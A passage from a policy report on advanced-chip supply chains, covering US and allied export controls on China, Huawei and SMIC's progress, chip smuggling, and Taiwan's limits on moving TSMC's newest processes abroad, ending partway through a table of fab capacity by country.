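No single country's programme covers every step from design to packaging, so cooperation could in principle save a lot of money. So far, companies have done most of the cooperating. TSMC shares ownership of its Japanese and German plants with local customers, and Rapidus depends on IBM. Governments have cooperated less closely on planning new fabs than on restricting China's access to chipmaking machines, many of which come from Japan and the Netherlands.

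The broadest government initiative is the Pax Silica declaration, which the United States launched in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, attended the first meeting but did not sign the declaration there.

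Taiwan, which most of the signatories do not recognise as a state, also took part in that meeting but did not sign the declaration. In January 2026 the offices that unofficially represent the United States and Taiwan signed a separate statement supporting the declaration's aims.

Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration. Its signatories promise to work together on investment and on reducing dependence on unreliable suppliers, but the declaration does not set aside money, assign production to particular countries or require members to share chips in a shortage. If Taiwan's supply were cut off, the lack of a sharing requirement would matter most, because Japan, South Korea and the United States would have most of the remaining advanced fabs and each would be under pressure to serve its own companies first.

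## Export controls on China and their effect on dependence on Taiwan

Since 2020, US export controls have cut Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, off from TSMC. Together with Japanese and Dutch rules, they have also kept Chinese companies from buying the fastest AI processors and many of the machines that make advanced chips. The controls affect who buys Taiwan's chips, where foreign companies expand and how much China depends on the island, although they do not themselves add fabs outside Taiwan.

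### From arms control to national rules

The main international agreement on such controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. It replaced a Cold War body through which Western countries had withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members keep common lists of conventional weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list includes some chips and chipmaking machines, including EUV lithography machines. The lists are not legally binding, so each member writes its own export law and makes its own licensing decisions.

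Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can change its control lists only by consensus, and Russia is a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the group could rarely agree on new controls for advanced technology. This was one reason the United States used national rules instead. Another was that American officials wanted to restrict China in particular, and Wassenaar's lists do not single out any country.

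American rules alone would have left gaps, because other countries make some of the most important machines. These include ASML's EUV machines and those that Nikon and Canon of Japan make for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method (Bean and Kuehn, 2024, *Building Resilient Supply Chains*). Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands added a licence requirement for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September, and it had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Neither country's rules name China. Some American lawmakers want both countries to go further, and one Senate proposal would compel them to match US restrictions (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

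No arms-control treaty guarantees the supply of chips or gives fabs special protection. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian factories, but a fab that supplies an enemy's armed forces could count as a military target, and a blockade could stop its production without an attack. Some AI safety researchers have proposed treaties under which inspectors would monitor fabs and track AI chips, but these are meant to limit dangerous AI, not to secure supply from Taiwan, and no government appears to have taken them up.

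### The talks of September and November 2026

No published account of the meetings between Trump and Xi suggests that they negotiated over fabs or chip supply. In Washington on 24 September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, although China's account did (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026).

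When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. China's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Export controls are part of the trade truce that the United States and China reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on a blacklisted company to any firm it owns at least half of. In return, China suspended a package of controls on rare earths, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The suspension of the Affiliates Rule now runs until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

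China has also suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, some of which chipmakers use. The suspension was due to expire in late November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Retaliatory bans like this one could make the new fabs in America harder to supply, and stockpiles or other suppliers would take time to arrange.

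### How the American rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences.

| Date | Rule | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Stops TSMC from making Huawei's chips |
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and equipment | Requires licences for fast AI chips and for machines going to advanced Chinese fabs |
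| October 2023 | Revision | Covers more chips and more countries |
| December 2024 | Revision | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more machines |
| January 2025 | Foundry due diligence rule | Makes foundries check what they are making, and for whom |
| January 2026 | New policy on Nvidia's H200 | Lets officials approve some sales to China |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Covers foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

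*The main American controls on advanced chips for China, by date of issue.*

American export controls can apply to chips made in Taiwan, as the rule for Huawei shows. The United States had blacklisted Huawei in 2019, but TSMC could keep supplying it because chips made in Taiwan contained little American material. In May 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to foreign-made chips that were the "direct product" of American technology, meaning that a fab had used American machines or software to make them, as every advanced fab does. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders at once and sent its last shipments that September. In August BIS extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, so that Huawei could not get around it by buying those.

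The October 2022 rules applied the same principle to AI chips for the whole of China. They limited a chip's computing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that had the same computing power but slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed test and relied on measures of computing power, which also covered these versions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the revision as an effort to close loopholes. Since then Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have also needed licences, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

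For logic chips, the equipment controls cover machines for Chinese fabs that work at roughly 14 nm to 16 nm or below, so they start at a much older technology than the leading edge. Americans also need a licence to install or service equipment in such fabs, which matters because complex machines need frequent maintenance from the companies that built them.

### Checks by foundries

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The design matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

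The case exposed a weakness in the controls. A foundry knows the layout of a die but may not know who will use it, or how many dies the customer will combine in one package. The rule of January 2025 therefore requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a 14 nm to 16 nm process or below is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome that presumption if the designer is on an approved list or meets certain conditions, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Most phone processors are under that limit, while a Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors (Harit and Budania, 2026, *The Global Microchip Conflict*).

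The November 2026 rule narrows these exceptions for designers that are based in certain countries or have parent companies there. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies elsewhere, but the change may also slow legitimate orders. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports fears that the rule will hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies, which had used the packagers' exception to process foreign designers' orders quickly. TSMC has to make the same checks, but losing new customers could hurt Samsung more because Samsung still needs to win customers from TSMC.

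### Licences for foreign-owned fabs in China

The 2022 equipment rules also threatened fabs that companies from allied countries already ran in China. TSMC makes 16 nm and 28 nm chips in Nanjing. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. BIS first gave the companies temporary permission to bring in American equipment, then made that permission open-ended.

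In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the open-ended permissions at the end of the year. It said it would license what the fabs needed to keep running, but not machines to expand them or upgrade their technology. The companies received annual licences for 2026, but they cannot plan far ahead on these because machines can take more than a year to order, install and adjust. The policy therefore discourages new investment.

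### The changing rules on Nvidia's sales

American policy on AI chip sales to China has reversed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and in July it said sales could resume. In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200, subject to a 25 percent charge, which the government now collects as a tariff (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

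In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China and began considering each one on its merits (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. It must also certify that making the chips will not take foundry capacity from American buyers of similar or more advanced chips.

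Chinese companies had also been using American chips by renting time on them in foreign data centres. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million. About 760 H200s or at most 400 Blackwell processors would reach it, which is a small number for a modern AI data centre.

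Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports.

The new rule may not last in its present form. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, and the administration is divided. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the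 November summit left open.

### Who gets TSMC's capacity

The controls are mainly meant to deny China computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses the bureau wants to prevent. Export rules rarely deal with American buyers' supply as well, but the H200 policy does so through its condition on foundry capacity.

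When China loses access to TSMC, other customers can use the capacity. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019 and provided about 14 percent of its revenue. TSMC's revenue still grew by about 31 percent in dollar terms in 2020, because other companies quickly took Huawei's place. Other customers would also take up the capacity if the United States stopped H200 exports today. TSMC makes the H200 on a process closely related to Blackwell's and packages it with CoWoS, so each one sold to China uses wafers and packaging that American buyers want.

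This helps American companies in a shortage but not in a cutoff, because the extra chips come from the same fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. An American company that builds more of its business on those chips may even lose more if the supply is cut off.

### Where foreign companies build

Export controls have given foreign chipmakers a strong reason not to expand in China. Harit and Budania observe that TSMC has cut back its advanced expansion there and invested more in the United States, Japan and Europe. But the controls probably did not move any leading-edge fab. TSMC's newest Chinese process is 16 nm, Taiwan separately limits what the company may take to China, and firms that accept CHIPS Act money agree to further restrictions.

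The effect is greater for memory, because Samsung and SK hynix make a large part of their output in China. If they cannot upgrade their fabs there, they will have to put newer production elsewhere, most likely in South Korea. This shift would not reduce dependence on Taiwan, which makes much less memory than logic. The controls can also work against American plans. Solidigm, for example, cancelled its two New York plants after failing to get export licences for Dalian.

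### SMIC and Huawei

Without the controls, China might have become a second source of leading-edge chips. Its largest foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), tried to buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, but the Dutch government stopped the sale. SMIC has since made advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have to expose some layers several times to print features that an EUV machine can print in one exposure. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance to misalign the pattern.

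SMIC has made chips on a 7 nm-class process for Huawei's phones since 2023. In December 2025 TechInsights found that another Huawei phone processor was made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. N+3 improves on the 7 nm process but packs transistors less densely than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TSMC began making 2 nm chips in volume at about the same time.

SMIC does not publish its yields or its output of advanced chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors were usable, twice the share a year earlier. That figure is weak evidence of the yield in late 2026, because SMIC has had almost two years to raise it.

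Estimates of Huawei's output vary just as much. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI processors that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026. Each processor contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and a wafer fits roughly 80 such dies. At a yield of 40 percent, 600,000 processors would need about 3,100 wafers a month, compared with TSMC's target of 165,000 a month for its 3 nm process alone.

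Huawei may be limited by memory as well as wafers. Its processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei had relied on foreign suppliers for and which the United States restricted in December 2024. Huawei has since developed its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Huawei has made substantial progress recently. In September 2026 it brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT processor by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). But Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). This admission is more informative than the launch dates, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its shortages.

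Huawei says its Ascend processors now outsell Nvidia's in China, but concedes that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Sales rankings are a poor measure of the technology when the rules keep Nvidia's best products out of the market. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, cites an estimate of unclear origin that Huawei's 910C has 60 to 70 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, when running language models. Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by linking more of them together, which takes more electricity and wafers.

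The controls have held SMIC back, which has probably kept Taiwan's share of advanced production higher than it would otherwise be. American buyers have lost little security, because China could withhold its own chips in the same crisis that cut off Taiwan's. A country that expected to stay neutral in such a crisis might value a Chinese supplier as a backup.

The controls give Chinese companies more freedom to buy equipment for older processes than for advanced ones, and the companies have built a great deal of capacity for making older chips. This could create a new dependence on China for the chips that cars and factory machines use. Europe's and Japan's subsidised plants for older chips will have to compete with the Chinese output.

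### China's own stake in Taiwanese chips

China still relies heavily on Taiwan for chips. It imports close to $90 billion of Taiwanese chips a year, according to Harit and Budania. Factories in China put many of these chips into phones and computers for foreign brands, so the figure reflects China's role in assembling electronics as well as its own consumption.

Export controls reduced Chinese companies' share of TSMC's revenue from about a fifth in 2019 to 11 percent in 2024. Their purchases still rose from about $7 billion to about $10 billion because TSMC's total revenue grew so much. The rules stop TSMC from making powerful AI processors for Chinese customers, but it can still make many of their phone, car and consumer chips.

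China's AI industry has also kept using Taiwanese fabs in ways the rules were meant to prevent. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through intermediaries. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, put the number at almost three million. Those quantities would be enough for 1 million to 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C processors, at least five times what Kessler thought the company could make in 2025. Some of the growth in Huawei's output has therefore come from Taiwanese dies, and estimates of SMIC's progress that ignore them are too high.

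Smugglers also supply finished processors. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little of the smuggling can be observed directly.

The best-known current case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia processors to China. BIS began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and BIS issued its remote access rule the following week. ABC News reported that Megaspeed also rented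 computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. The new rule would require a licence for large arrangements of that kind.

The processors that China rents or smuggles are still made in Taiwan, so a cutoff of Taiwanese supply would stop China from getting more of them. If the United States enforces its export controls better, China will lose less from a cutoff because it will already have lost access to these chips. This may or may not make China more willing to fight.

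### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers. Before 2022, Chinese fabs had good commercial reasons to buy proven foreign machines, and Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's processors. The controls gave both groups a reason to help domestic suppliers improve. Sales at Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose nearly twentyfold in a year to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Hart attributes this to customers switching to domestic chips after the controls tightened.

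The critics also point to the cost for American companies, which use profits from sales to China to pay for research. Bean and Kuehn cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that estimated the controls reduced affected suppliers' stock-market value by $130 billion. That figure reflects investors' expectations, not sales already lost.

China's spending partly supports the argument. In May 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Chinese buyers spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, more than 40 percent of the world total, according to the industry association SEMI. But much of the equipment spending went to foreign toolmakers, as Chinese fabs stocked up before the rules tightened further. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity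 from domestic suppliers.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency. It created its first national chip fund in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 set targets for replacing foreign technology. They argue that without the controls, China would still have subsidised its own toolmakers while also buying EUV machines, and would now be further ahead.

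The evidence suggests that each side is right about a different part of the industry. The controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers and AI chip designers find customers, but they do not seem to have helped SMIC catch up with TSMC. SMIC's first 7 nm phone processor for Huawei appeared in 2023, five years after TSMC's. The processor made on SMIC's N+3 process appeared in 2025, five years after TSMC made a 5 nm one for Huawei, and N+3 is less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process.

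A Chinese EUV machine would change this comparison more than further improvements to DUV would. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Building many reliable machines would take longer still, so SMIC will probably depend on DUV for its advanced chips for the rest of the decade.

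## Taiwan's limits on moving its newest processes abroad

Taiwan's government also influences where TSMC makes its newest chips. It reviews large investments abroad, punishes the theft of important technologies and expects overseas fabs to stay one or two generations behind those at home. That last expectation is not written into law, and so far it has delayed TSMC's American fabs less than construction has.

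### Review of investments abroad

A Taiwanese company needs approval from the Ministry of Economic Affairs before it invests more than NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million) abroad. The ministry can refuse if the investment would harm national security or the economy. After TSMC announced its $100 billion expansion in Arizona in 2025, Kuo Jyh-huei, then the economy minister, told legislators that the government could block it on those grounds, Taiwan News reported.

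Taiwan's economics ministry has approved seven TSMC investments in Arizona since 2020, worth $44 billion, according to Newtalk's *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元 經部：預期持續送件審查* (2026). The largest was $20 billion in July 2026, for fabs and advanced packaging plants (CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026)). The approved total is a sixth of TSMC's $265 billion plan, partly because the ministry reviews the equity that TSMC puts into its American subsidiary, not everything the subsidiary spends. TSMC also applies in stages, so the government will have more chances to object.

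The review covers technology as well as money. In 2024 the ministry approved TSMC's second Kumamoto plant for 6 nm to 12 nm chips, and TSMC needed new approval to switch it to 3 nm. The ministry approved the switch in March 2026, under a plan for 15,000 wafers a month (Tseng and Shih (2026), in *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). That capacity is more than twice what Japan later approved for the first phase.

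Taiwan restricts investment in China much more strictly than investment elsewhere. The economist Lee Wen-chieh called this a "dual-track" policy in *Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions* (Focus Taiwan, 2025). Approved investment abroad tripled to $61.26 billion in the first seven months of 2026, mainly because of TSMC (*Led by TSMC, January-July outbound investments soar 200%*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

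In April 2025 the legislature passed a stronger version of the review, in Article 22 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025). Companies would need approval for large investments and for those in certain countries, industries or technologies. If an investment later harmed national security, the ministry could order the company to correct the problem or, in serious cases, to withdraw. But the article does not mention process generations, and it takes effect only on a date set by the cabinet. The cabinet had not set one when Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) described the law in *Taiwan Trends and Developments*, and no later announcement has been found.

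The new article would change less for TSMC than for smaller investors, because every TSMC fab already costs far more than NT$1.5 billion. The power to order a withdrawal is new but would be hard to use, because even if Taiwan told TSMC to sell an American fab, the machines would stay in Arizona.

### Protected technologies and staff

Taiwan strengthened its penalties for economic espionage in 2022 (Chung and Liu, 2022, *Law to combat espionage takes effect*). The government keeps a list of the core technologies these laws protect, including chipmaking at 14 nm and below, AI chip design and some kinds of advanced packaging. Since April 2023, people who work on core technologies with state funding have needed permission to travel to or through China (Taipei Times, 2023).

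These laws are mainly meant to stop secrets from reaching China. They do not prevent TSMC from using its own technology in an approved fab elsewhere. All the processes TSMC has announced for Arizona are below 14 nm, so being on the list cannot mean that a process is banned from going abroad.

### The unwritten generation rule

The rule is usually called "N-1" or "N-2", where N is the newest process in volume production in Taiwan. Under N-1, an overseas fab must be at least one generation behind, and under N-2 at least two. (N-2 has nothing to do with N2, TSMC's name for its 2 nm process.)

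Officials began with N-1, the weaker version of the rule. Wu Cheng-wen, the science minister, told the legislature in November 2024 that Taiwan could insist on it, according to 陳's *德州2031才量產 台灣已拚1.4奈米* (2026). In March 2025 another minister said the rule would apply to TSMC's new American investment (TVBS News, *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment*, 2025). The next month, Premier Cho Jung-tai linked N-1 to the new Article 22, although its wording is general, as heise online's *Now official* pointed out. Later reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*, described a move to N-2.

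On 8 December 2026 the legislator Liu Shu-pin asked Wu and Cho for the legal basis of N-2. Both admitted that the rule is not written down, according to 蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). Wu called it a consensus with the industry and said the government has a representative on TSMC's board. Cho called it a shared understanding that the core technology and research will stay in Taiwan. Liu objected that, without a law or penalties, companies could leave if Taiwan became unstable.

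The government has some power to enforce the rule because it can refuse an investment on security grounds. But it can also relax the rule without asking the legislature, and nobody outside the government can check how strictly it applies the rule in a particular case.

### How to count a generation

Wu told legislators that the next generation is roughly the current size multiplied by 0.7, an old rule of thumb in chipmaking. Shrinking every part of a circuit to 0.7 times its length and width cuts the circuit's area by about half. By this rule, the generation after 2 nm is 1.4 nm, which TSMC calls A14, and the one after that is about 1 nm. The calculation is only a convention, like the node names.

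TSMC's A16 process is harder to assign to a generation. Its name suggests 1.6 nm, which is less than a full step from 2 nm. It uses the same kind of transistor as N2 but delivers power from the back of the wafer. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes A14, not A16, as the company's next generation. However, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* noted that TSMC expected to have two flagship processes from late 2026, A16 and an improved version of N2. If officials count A16 as a separate generation, TSMC can take older processes abroad sooner.

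| Date | Newest generation in Taiwan | TSMC's newest process abroad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 3 nm | N4 begins in Arizona | One generation |
| Late 2025 | 2 nm begins | N4 in Arizona | Two |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 2 nm | N3 due in Arizona | One |
| Second half of 2028 | 1.4 nm due | N3 in Arizona, and in Kumamoto from December | Two |
| By the end of the decade | 1.4 nm | N2 due in Arizona | One |
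| 2031 | Not announced | 2 nm or newer in Texas, if TSMC builds there | At least one |

*Gaps use Wu's method and count A16 as part of the 2 nm generation. Future dates are TSMC's targets.*

Wu said that TSMC complies with N-2 because Taiwan will have moved on to 1.4 nm by the time Arizona makes 3 nm chips. He expected 1.4 nm production to start in the second half of 2027. In July 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that A14, the company's 1.4 nm process, would reach volume production in 2028 (TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026)). In November the company specified the second half of 2028. Wu may have been thinking of trial production. On TSMC's dates, Arizona will be only one generation behind for about a year, which satisfies N-1 but not N-2.

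### Does the rule or construction hold Arizona back?

The time needed to build and equip the fab, rather than Taiwan's rules, has limited 3 nm production in Arizona. The N-1 rule has allowed TSMC to make 3 nm chips abroad since late 2025, when it began 2 nm production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. The second Arizona fab's building was already finished by then, but TSMC needs until the third quarter of 2027 to equip it and start production. A strict N-2 rule would delay the start by about a year. The government seems unlikely to insist on a strict rule, since Wu says the current schedule already complies.

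The rule could matter more for 2 nm, which the third Arizona fab might start producing in volume as early as autumn 2028. An N-1 rule would cause little or no delay, because it would allow this production as soon as A14 is in volume production in Taiwan. Under a strict N-2 rule, TSMC would have to wait for a process of about 1 nm. Wei has given dates only as far as A13 and A12, which are due in 2029 and are too close to A14 to count as a new generation by Wu's method. Taiwan would then have to delay the fab, count the generations differently or drop N-2.

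TSMC would probably start its new processes in Taiwan even without the rule. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and reach large-scale production. TSMC's engineers in Taiwan can solve problems faster in a nearby fab than in one across the Pacific. The rule has therefore had little effect on TSMC so far. It would start to constrain the company if it wanted to develop a process in Arizona, where it plans to open a research centre.

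### Controls on sales to Huawei and SMIC

Taiwan treats China very differently. In June 2025 its trade authority added 601 organisations from several countries, including Huawei, SMIC and some of their subsidiaries, to its export-control list for strategic high-tech goods. Taiwanese exporters now need a government licence to send controlled goods to any organisation on the list.

TSMC had already stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, so the change probably matters more to firms that sell materials and equipment for fabs. In October 2023, Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build fabs in China. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, looked into the case of four companies and asked whether the rules on exports and investment had gaps. It warned that the United States might retaliate if it thought Taiwan was helping China's technology industry.

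A year after the listing, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was still not a crime in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). A list of named companies also does little to stop smugglers who sell through unlisted firms. In November 2026 the economy ministry was planning to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule as part of the trade agreement with Washington (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). That could let Taiwanese prosecutors pursue smugglers whom only the United States can pursue now.

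### Taiwan's answer to American targets

President Trump said on 1 July 2026 that the United States could have half of the chip market by the time he leaves office. Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economy minister, replied the next day that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and CoWoS packaging plants under construction or planned in Taiwan. He said that however many fabs the United States builds, "it won't be that many" (ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026)).

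Two weeks later TSMC raised its plan for Arizona to about 12 plants, which is closer to 16 than Kung's remark suggested. But Taiwan's new plants will add to a much larger base. In September the ministry counted 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants already running in Taiwan and 13 under construction. If TSMC completes those 13 and all 12 in Arizona, Arizona will have 27 percent of the plants. This is a rough measure, because the plants differ in size and purpose, but it is close to TSMC's forecast of about 30 percent for 2 nm and newer chips.

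The new Taiwanese plants are spread across Hsinchu, Taichung, Chiayi, Tainan and Kaohsiung, and include a new Taichung site for the new A14 process. TSMC is also expanding an existing process by adding 3 nm capacity in Tainan (CNA, *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan*, 2026).

Taiwan has rejected specific American targets. When Lutnick proposed an even split in 2025, Vice Premier Cheng said that Taiwan had never promised one and would not agree to it. In February 2026 Taiwan called moving 40 percent of its chip capacity "impossible", according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The economy ministry's policy is to keep the largest capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete supplier network in Taiwan.

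The two governments may disagree less than these statements imply. The Stimson Center describes the American goal as meeting 40 percent of US demand for advanced chips, which is different from moving 40 percent of Taiwan's capacity. Suppose American companies buy three-quarters of TSMC's 2 nm and newer chips. If TSMC's Arizona plants had 30 percent of its capacity for those chips and sold only to American companies, they would meet 40 percent of those companies' demand while Taiwan kept most of the production. But Arizona will not reach that share until well after Trump's term ends.

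### Reasons to stay and pressures to leave

Taiwan's government wants to keep the industry partly for its jobs. The new Article 22 lets the ministry refuse an investment if the company has an unresolved major labour dispute. The legislative documents include the example of a company that closes a factory in bad faith and moves its capital abroad at its workers' expense (Lee 2025, *Corporate Double Exposure*).

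The shortage of skilled staff is a more immediate concern. Liu told the legislature that the number of science and engineering graduates had fallen from 135,000 to 91,500 a year in two decades. Universities produce about 5,000 people a year with semiconductor-related master's degrees or doctorates, which Wu admitted is not enough. Sending engineers to Phoenix leaves TSMC with fewer for its fabs at home. But the shortage is also a reason to expand abroad, where TSMC can recruit from a different workforce. Cho said that companies should develop local workers overseas because Taiwan cannot supply them all.

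Security is another reason for the limits. Many Taiwanese believe that their country's importance in chipmaking, known as the "silicon shield", protects them from attack. The Stimson Center says the American push to move production out of Taiwan has reduced their trust in the United States.

Taiwan's reliance on imported energy, its droughts and its shortage of land make it harder for chipmakers to keep expanding there. In July 2026 legislators argued over a proposal to make large electricity users build their own generation and storage (三立新聞網's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* (2026)), which would add to the cost of a Taiwanese fab. Sites are also easier to find in America, where TSMC's possible site in Texas has room for several fabs. In Taiwan the company has to fit new ones into science parks on a crowded island. Its next Tainan fab, planned for completion in 2028, had to go through an environmental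 review before construction (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC aims to complete new Tainan fab in 2028 amid AI-driven expansion* (2026)).

American tariffs give Taiwan's government another reason to be flexible. If Taiwan used a strict N-2 rule to stop TSMC from equipping an Arizona fab, the company's duty-free quota under the January 2026 memorandum could shrink, and more of Taiwan's chip exports could be exposed to any future tariff.

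## How much advanced supply would survive the loss of Taiwan

If Taiwan's exports stopped today, fabs elsewhere could keep making leading-edge wafers, but few of those wafers could become finished AI processors because most of the packaging plants are in Taiwan. The fairest way to compare the American, Japanese and European programmes is to count the leading-edge chips that companies can both make and package without Taiwan.

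### Capacity by country

Chipmakers rarely publish the capacity of individual fabs, so most available numbers are estimates. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relayed press reports that TSMC would soon be able to start 180,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm process, up from nearly 150,000 in the first half of the year. According to the reports, 2 nm capacity would reach close to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. All of this 3 nm and 2 nm capacity is in Taiwan.

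Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona at about 40,000 wafers a month once it is fully running. PolicyRisk and the market research firm Industrial Info both put TSMC's first Arizona fab at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month.

| Place | Company and process | Wafers a month, end of 2026 | Wafers a month promised | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TSMC, 4 nm | 10,000–30,000 (estimate) | No figure | CoWoS only in Taiwan until 2028 |
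| United States | TSMC, 3 nm and 5 nm | None | 50,000 (estimate), from late 2027 | As above |
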